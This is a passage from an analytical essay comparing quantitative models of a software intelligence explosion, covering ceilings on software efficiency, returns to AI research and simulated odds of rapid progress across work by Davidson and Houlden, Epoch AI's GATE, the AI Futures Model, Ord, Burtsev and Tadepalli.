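If r starts at 1.2, the ceiling makes little difference. Raising it by ten orders of magnitude adds less than two years' worth of progress to the first year. If r starts at 2.4, software covers more than 90% of the distance to the ceiling within a year, so the ceiling almost entirely determines the size of the explosion.

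With every input at its middle value, software efficiency never gets close to the ceiling. It doubles about 35 times in the first year but only 11 times in the second. After ten years it has covered about two-thirds of the distance to the ceiling, and progress has almost stopped. The last few doublings would each take thousands or even millions of times as long as the one before. Even within this model, an explosion would in practice stop short of the ceiling unless r starts well above 1.

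In the formula, p and N appear only as a product, so doubling p has the same effect on the peak as doubling the distance to the ceiling. With r₀ at 2.4 and the middle ceiling, the peak is 7 times the starting pace if p is 0.15 and about 3,000 times if p is 0.6. The highest value of p is four times the lowest, while the most distant ceiling is only 2.7 times as far away as the nearest. The choice of p therefore affects the peak more than the choice of ceiling does, but there is no good evidence for the value of p.

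Even rounding noticeably changes the result. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, which the paper rounds up to 4. Using 3.3 would lower the peak from 55 to about 28.

At the peak pace, 55 times the starting pace, software doubles every five hours. Training runs now take about three months, so developers would have to make them much shorter. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of the model in which part of each software gain goes into faster training. If the pace would otherwise double after every five doublings of software, in this version it doubles after every six instead. The results hardly changed, and the chance of a very large explosion rose from 17% to 19%. Developers in this version can also let training runs lengthen again as progress slows, so the pace falls more gradually as well as rising more gradually.

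### What the simulation found

| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden ask readers to trust at most one significant figure, so their headline results are about 60% and 20%. Each year in the table means a year of progress at recent rates, with software and compute both improving. If compute is fixed, three years of this progress requires six years' worth of software progress at recent rates, or 24 doublings. For comparison, they say that getting from GPT-2 to ChatGPT took three years.

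The chance of getting at least three years depends mostly on r. On the logarithmic scale, 58% of the range for r lies above 1, almost the same as the simulated result. A few explosions with r just above 1 fall short because they start slowly, and a few with r below 1 reach three years because the initial speed-up is large. The ceiling matters little because even the nearest one allows six years. A commenter in the paper's online discussion reported that the gradual fall in r lowers the chance by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

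The ceiling matters much more for the chance of ten years of progress. In 40% of runs, the ceiling is less than ten years of progress away, so reaching ten is impossible whatever the other inputs are. If an explosion needed only an r above 1 and a ceiling beyond ten years, the chance would be 58% × 60%, or 35%. The commenter tested nearly this case by keeping r constant until software hit the ceiling, and the simulation gave 33%. Without a ceiling, it gave about 60%. The ceiling therefore lowers the chance from about 60% to 33% by cutting explosions off, and the assumption that r falls as software approaches the ceiling lowers it to 18%.

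Davidson's rerun from section 4 allowed up to 16 OOMs of gains beyond the brain instead of 10, which put the most distant ceiling 22 OOMs away. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year barely changed. The chance of ten years in one rose by about 10 percentage points, and the chance of 15 years in four months rose from almost zero to about 10%. Only a tenth of the ceilings in the original runs were at least 15 years of progress away, compared with 44% in the new ones. The most extreme outcomes had looked nearly impossible mainly because Davidson and Houlden had capped the possible gains beyond the brain at 10 OOMs.

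Another version of the model starts before full automation and lets the speed-up from AI build over five years. Because software has further to go at that point, r has a middle value of 1.7 and the ceiling is 9 to 19 years away. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year rises only from 56% to 59%, but the chance of at least ten years of progress nearly doubles, from 17% to 32%. Davidson attributes this to the higher values for r and the distance to the ceiling, since a gradual start with the original values makes the explosion slower. The algebra supports this, because with the middle values in this version, the pace at full strength would peak at about ten times its starting value, compared with 1.3 times in the main version.

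All these results assume fixed compute. If compute keeps growing, automation can make software progress much faster even when r is below 1. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* provides estimates for this case. Suppose r is 0.5 and compute doubles. If software also doubles as a result, the chips can do four times as much AI research, which is two doublings of effort. At an r of 0.5, these produce one doubling of software, so in the long run software and compute grow at the same rate. Progress is faster than before, but it doesn't keep accelerating without more chips.

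### The assumption that r falls in equal steps

In the model, r must reach zero at the ceiling, but it need not fall by the same amount at every doubling. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that assuming that it does could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse while software is still far below the ceiling, for instance because further progress requires enormous experiments. They might also stay close to their present level until software is within one order of magnitude of the ceiling.

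The table compares these possibilities for a ceiling 11 years away, with p at 0.3.

| How r behaves | Peak pace, r₀ = 1.2 | Peak pace, r₀ = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant for the first OOM, then below 1 | 1.3 times | 2.6 times |
| Falls in equal steps | 1.3 times | 55 times |
| Constant until the last OOM | 16 times | 16,000 times |

The ceiling is the same in all three rows, so the shape of the decline in r can matter far more than whether the ceiling is 6 or 16 OOMs away. In the most extreme case, with the usual eightfold initial speed-up, software would double every minute, which is hard to reconcile with any need to train models or run experiments.

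The model's equal steps also mean that a nearer ceiling makes r fall faster from the first doubling. This is odd, because a researcher improving today's software faces the same problems whether the limit is 6 or 16 OOMs away. If r instead depended on local conditions, such as how many ideas remain in the current approach, the distance to the ceiling would affect only when progress had to stop.

Davidson and Houlden justify a falling r partly by observing that returns diminish faster in most fields than they have in software, which might come to resemble those fields as it matures. That is a good reason to expect r to fall, but it doesn't show that the rate of the fall depends on the ceiling. Davidson has said that the model is probably too aggressive when r starts high. If r starts at 4 and the ceiling is 15 OOMs away, lowering r in equal steps keeps progress accelerating for more than 11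 OOMs, whereas he thinks r could well fall below 1 after only a few.

The history in section 5 doesn't support any smooth decline. Merge sort was close to its limit almost from the start, while the NanoGPT speedrun slowed for more than a year before a sixfold jump. A real explosion might stall and restart in the same way, in which case an average decline would be a poor guide to its speed in any particular year.

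### One number for all of software

The simulation counts every improvement as extra copies of the AI, even one that makes the AI smarter, because it uses the single number that a commenter objected to (see section 1).

Another commenter doubted that the conversion works for very capable systems, because perhaps no number of ordinary researchers could do what one far more intelligent researcher can. Davidson replied that he estimates the value of a small increase in ability and assumes that each further increase of the same size multiplies a researcher's usefulness by the same factor. For example, if a slightly better researcher is as useful as three average ones, a researcher one step better still is as useful as nine. The model also assumes that additional copies never stop being useful. Davidson thinks this is unrealistic for real copies but reasonable for copies that stand for greater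 ability, and he hopes that the two simplifications roughly cancel out.

The commenter thought the value of intelligence might increase above the human range. Human researchers have already found the ideas that are easy for humans, but the first AI to surpass them could find many that are easy only for it. Davidson agreed that this would probably raise his estimate. His comparison with the survey of top experts suggested the opposite, and neither argument is based on observations of superhuman researchers.

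The conversion also makes the ceiling look further away than it would for efficiency alone. Davidson and Houlden estimate that r is between 1 and 2 if software gains only reduce the compute needed to run AI. Their method in section 1 converts 11 OOMs of training efficiency to 5.5 to 11 OOMs of runtime efficiency, which is 18 to 37 doublings, compared with 88 in the model. With r₀ at 2 and p at 0.3, progress would then peak at two to three times its starting pace instead of 17 times. Most of the acceleration in that example comes from counting greater ability as extra copies, and the factor for that conversion comes from small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity.

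## Ceilings in other takeoff models

Davidson and Houlden set the ceiling in their simulation at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI that can do all AI research. Other models of AI takeoff (the transition from AI that does some human work to AI that does all of it and more) treat the ceiling differently.

Three of these models produce forecasts. Open Philanthropy published Davidson's Full Takeoff Model in 2023, and an online version lets readers change its assumptions. GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, simulates how investment in AI leads to automation and economic growth. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents a new model from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*.

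Three others are mainly theoretical. Ord studies the mathematics of runaway growth, as does Burtsev (2026) in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* works out when progress in efficiency and capability can sustain an explosion.

| Model | Ceiling on software? | Value | How progress slows | Effect on the forecast |
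|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Yes | About 12 OOMs above 2020 software | Stops at the cap | Small before full automation, larger afterwards |
| GATE | Yes | 4 OOMs above 2025 software (range 2 to 12) | Growth rate falls by the same amount with each OOM | Determines how much progress must come from chips |
| AI Futures Model | Yes, at the "limits of intelligence" | Not expressed in OOMs | Levels off | Usually slows takeoff a little |
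| Ord | Yes, in general form | Left open | A damping term takes over | Turns runaway growth into an S-curve |
| Burtsev | Yes, for each research paradigm | Set to 1 by definition | Falls with a power of the remaining distance | Ends self-amplification below the ceiling |
| Tadepalli | No | None | No slowdown from a ceiling | Progress can accelerate without end |

### Davidson's 2023 cap

The Full Takeoff Model starts from the compute needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, where AGI means AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Davidson's middle estimate of this requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP. In Epoch AI's account of the argument, better software might eventually lower it to 10²⁴ FLOP, the compute of a human lifetime, which gives 12 orders of magnitude of possible improvement.

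That 12-OOM cap has the same endpoint as the 4 OOMs between AI and the brain in section 3. If a developer reaches AGI with 10²⁸ FLOP, software has already improved by 8 of the 12 OOMs and 4 remain. The 2023 cap therefore allows software to become only as efficient as a brain. Davidson and Houlden's ceiling is higher because they added gains beyond the brain in 2025.

The cap has little effect on the model's main forecast, which is how long AI takes to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. Davidson's best guess is that this takes 4 OOMs more effective compute, though anything from 1 to 8 seems plausible. Only part of that increase comes from software, with the rest coming from better chips and larger budgets. With his best-guess inputs, the transition takes about 12 years if AI doesn't help with research or economic growth, and about 5 if it does. The median across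 all simulations is about 3 years. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which accompanies the online version, gives 3.6 years.

The cap could matter more after AGI. Davidson expected superintelligence to follow in less than a year. He reasoned that AGI would increase software research effort more than tenfold, when software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. If ten times the effort meant ten times the pace, efficiency would double 10 times in a year, a gain of 3 OOMs. That fits within the 4 OOMs left in the example above, but a developer who had reached AGI with only 10²⁶ FLOP would have 2 OOMs left and would hit the cap within the year.

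### GATE and the need for chips

In GATE, the growth rate of software efficiency is

growth rate = growth rate without a ceiling × (1 − s/S)

where s is the number of OOMs gained since 2025 and S is the distance to the ceiling in 2025. Growth is at half strength when software is halfway to the ceiling, measured in OOMs.

Epoch AI calls the value of the ceiling highly speculative and offers three rough arguments for it. One is Davidson's estimate of 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs), which Epoch AI uses as the top of its range. But Davidson counts from 2020, and at the 0.4 OOMs a year that Epoch AI cites for language models, developers had already achieved about 2 of the 12 before GATE's simulation begins.

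Another argument uses a theorem that a neural network needs at least n × d parameters to fit n examples smoothly, where d is the number of dimensions in the data. For ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Epoch AI takes n as 1,000 and d as 40, and concludes that about 10¹¹ FLOP of training might be enough. One of the best classifiers used 4 × 10²¹, so the gap is over 10 OOMs. However, 1,000 is the number of categories in ImageNet, while n should be the number of examples, which is about 1.28 million in the usual training set. With that figure, the same calculation gives 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and a gap of 4.4 OOMs. Even this isn't a true limit, because the theorem is about fitting the training examples, not recognising new photographs.

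The default of 4 OOMs matches the third argument. Algorithms improved by about 4 OOMs in the decade after 2014, and Epoch AI thinks they will more likely than not improve by another 4. This guess about how long a trend will last is weak evidence about a limit. It also implies a higher default, because if the chance of at least 4 more OOMs is above 50%, the median estimate of the ceiling should be above 4.

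In GATE, a low ceiling on software efficiency means that developers need more chips. Automating every task takes 10^36.5 effective FLOP of training by default, and letting models reason for longer can replace 2.5 orders of magnitude of that. The remaining 10^34 must come from software efficiency and physical compute combined.

| Ceiling on software | Minimum physical training compute for full automation |
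|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 10³² FLOP |
| 4 OOMs (default) | 10³⁰ FLOP |
| 8 OOMs | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 12 OOMs | 10²² FLOP |

The default minimum is about 600 times the compute of the largest training run extrapolated for December 2026 in section 3. With a ceiling of 12 orders of magnitude, the minimum would be less than the compute used to train GPT-4. These minimums are optimistic, because growth slows long before software reaches the ceiling.

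GATE can't show how large a software-only explosion would be. Epoch AI warns that the model's predictions are probably poor after full automation. Its research input is also money, so better software speeds up research only by making the economy richer. If research input instead grew in step with software efficiency, then with GATE's default returns, each OOM of software would raise the growth rate by about 7%, but even a ceiling 12 OOMs away would lower it by 8% over the first OOM. Progress would therefore slow from the start, even though GATE's returns to software research are 1.25, above the usual threshold of 1.

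### The AI Futures Model

In the AI Futures Model, AI first automates coding, then matches the best human researchers, and then improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. The last stage depends mainly on "research taste", which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Better taste yields more progress per experiment, so it matters most when compute for experiments is scarce.

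Taste alone can drive an explosion if it improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In the median case under the December 2025 parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, taste improves too slowly for that, and each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the last. But the doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. In 17%, they speed up at least as much as in the older *AI 2027* model, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

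The analysis behind the 38% leaves out the ceiling. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the limits of intelligence slow progress somewhat but usually don't greatly affect the takeoff to superintelligence. One reason may be that the model's threshold for superintelligence is fairly close. A superintelligence in this model is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. By Greenblatt's estimate in section 4, 6 OOMs of effective compute would put AI ahead by about three times a similar gap. Twice the gap should therefore take less than 6 OOMs, the lowest ceiling Davidson and Houlden consider.

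The model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of fully automated coding, and 43% within three years. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. All these figures predate the speedup that METR found at Anthropic in October 2026.

### Software as the first of three explosions

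In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson and colleagues at Forethought estimate how much further progress could go if AI also improved chips and then built them. They add up the limits and give rough odds that progress would accelerate, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation.

| Type of explosion | What AI improves | Room before physical limits | Chance of acceleration | Longest delay in the loop |
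|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | 13 OOMs | About 50% | About 3 months, to train a new model |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | 19 OOMs | About 75% | Many months, to produce new chips |
| Full-stack | Software, chip technology and chip production | 24 OOMs, or 33 with all the sun's energy | About 90% | Years, to build chip plants |

The 13 OOMs for software consist of 5 to match human learning and 8 beyond it (the middle of a range of 4 to 12). Better chips add 6. For chip production, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI's share of the world's electricity could rise 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could supply 3,000 times today's energy. Together these give a factor of 300,000, which they round down to 5 OOMs. Capturing the rest of the sun's output from space would add another 9.

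The summary of *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* also gives 13 OOMs for software, but the main text gives 12 because it puts the gains beyond the brain at 7 OOMs instead of 8. The main text's totals are 18, 23 and 32. Davidson and Houlden's middle value for gains beyond the brain is also 7, but they assume a smaller training run, which gives their midpoint of 11. The midpoints of 13, 12 and 11 therefore reflect different choices of training budget and of gains beyond the brain, and aren't independent measurements.

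Adding the limits also assumes that the room for better software is the same at every compute budget. Section 1 gave reasons to doubt this. Software worth 13 OOMs on today's chips might be worth more or less on a trillion times as much hardware.

In Forethought's view, the explosion need not end when software reaches its ceiling. In one of its scenarios, software progress is very fast at first but slows after about 3 orders of magnitude, and slower explosions that involve chips follow later. These slower explosions may happen even if the software loop never accelerates. A low software ceiling would then delay much of the progress rather than prevent it.

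Forethought also suggests that progress might be at most 100 times as fast as in recent years, with effective training compute doubling about once a day. At that pace, 13 OOMs would take six weeks. One of section 7's examples exceeds this limit. At its peak, software doubles every five hours, which corresponds to effective training compute doubling every ten hours.

### Limits on height and limits on speed

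Ord shows how to add a ceiling to a model of runaway growth with a damping term, which starts out tiny and grows until it cancels the original growth. For ordinary exponential growth, the equation is

rate of change of A = kA − kA²/K

where A is the AI's capability, k is the growth rate without a limit and K is the ceiling. When A is far below K, the second term hardly matters. When A reaches K, the two terms are equal and progress stops, which produces an S-curve. The same method works for growth that is faster than exponential. Damping can also come from the strain of managing an ever larger or more complex system, in which case progress could stop well below the best possible software.

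Progress slows much later in this equation than in GATE. Burtsev instead makes the pace proportional to the remaining distance to the ceiling, raised to a power. A power of 1 gives GATE's rule, and Burtsev's main examples use 2. Burtsev measures capability by how far the cost of fixed research tasks has fallen, on a logarithmic scale, so the distance can be counted in OOMs. The table compares the three rules for a ceiling 12 OOMs away, leaving out everything else that affects the pace.

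| OOMs gained | GATE | Burtsev, power of 2 | Ord's S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% of the original pace | 56% | Over 99.9% |
| 6 | 50% | 25% | Over 99.9% |
| 9 | 25% | 6% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 8% | 0.7% | 90% |

Nobody has evidence about which of these shapes is right. Under the S-curve, researchers could get within 1 OOM of the ceiling with hardly any warning.

In Burtsev's model, progress amplifies itself as long as the boost from better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of further research. That difficulty grows without limit near the ceiling, so self-amplification must end before progress gets there. If 1% more efficiency always makes research 0.3% more productive, then with a power of 2, self-amplification ends 2.9 OOMs below the ceiling, whether the ceiling is 6 or 16 OOMs away. In Davidson and Houlden's model, acceleration ends after a fixed fraction of the distance, so it can end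 much further below the ceiling when the ceiling is distant. Burtsev's ceiling applies to a single research paradigm, and a major discovery could raise it.

Progress may reach a maximum speed long before it nears a ceiling. An AI that improves its successor has to go through a cycle of research, training and testing, and Ord doubts that this cycle can become arbitrarily short. If it can't take less than a time T, and each cycle multiplies capability by a fixed factor m, then from that point on

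capability after time t = starting capability × m^(t/T)

This is exponential growth, which may be extremely fast but no longer accelerates. Some cycles are very short. An AI can redesign the tools around itself in seconds, but Ord expects such gains to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change.

An example that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows how much a minimum cycle time can matter. AI researchers run on computers whose speed they double in two years. The faster computers let them make the next doubling in one year, the next in six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five take just under four years in total, and each one after that takes a month. An improvement of 13 OOMs, or 43 doublings, then takes seven years instead of just under four.

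Ord therefore expects steady exponential growth while humans do the research, then accelerating growth as automation shortens the cycle. Once the cycle reaches its minimum length, he expects exponential growth to continue at machine speed until capability approaches the ceiling. In this account, a higher ceiling makes the fast phase longer but no faster. In Solomonoff's example with the one-month minimum, raising the ceiling from 13 to 16 OOMs would add ten months at the same pace. In Davidson and Houlden's model, a higher ceiling also raises the peak speed.

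Burtsev finds a similar limit. When AI improvements feed back strongly enough to amplify themselves, adding compute or researchers speeds up progress only to a point. After that, the time an improvement takes to reach the next system determines the pace.

### Tadepalli's model without a ceiling

Tadepalli's model has no ceiling on efficiency, which means research output per unit of compute on the tasks AI can do. Efficiency can grow forever. Capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, approaches 100% but never reaches it. An explosion requires the returns to both to be above 1. The returns to efficiency are

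efficiency growth ÷ growth in research effort = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

where 0.92 corresponds to efficiency rising 2.5-fold a year. The returns to capability are 3.45. To estimate them, Tadepalli uses the length of task that AI can complete half the time, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software.

Tadepalli then draws the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges supported by published evidence. Efficiency passes its test in 56% of draws and capability in 85%. Both pass in 49%, but Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out compute for experiments.

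The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Its central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, so a modest change in the rate can switch the result, whereas capability is usually far from the threshold. The range for efficiency is also wide, from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

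Tadepalli combines four estimates of the rate. Dividing each by the same growth in research effort shows how much the result depends on which estimate is used.

| Evidence | Yearly efficiency gain | Returns to efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Falling cost of running open models at a fixed test score | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Language-model training, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
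| Gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

The figure in the last row, from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, leaves out all scale-dependent gains. It is probably too low even for fixed hardware, because only part of those gains requires training runs to keep growing (see section 5).

Tadepalli's definition of an explosion requires progress to keep accelerating as technology improves without limit, so any finite ceiling on efficiency would reduce the share of draws with an explosion from 49% to zero. The 49% is more useful when read as the share of draws in which returns are high enough to sustain acceleration until something outside the model stops it.

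As section 7 showed, the height of a ceiling matters a lot only when returns start well above 1. The lower of Tadepalli's two returns is above 2.2 in only 2.5% of draws. If these returns are comparable to Davidson and Houlden's, a typical explosion in Tadepalli's model would slow down well before reaching the ceiling.
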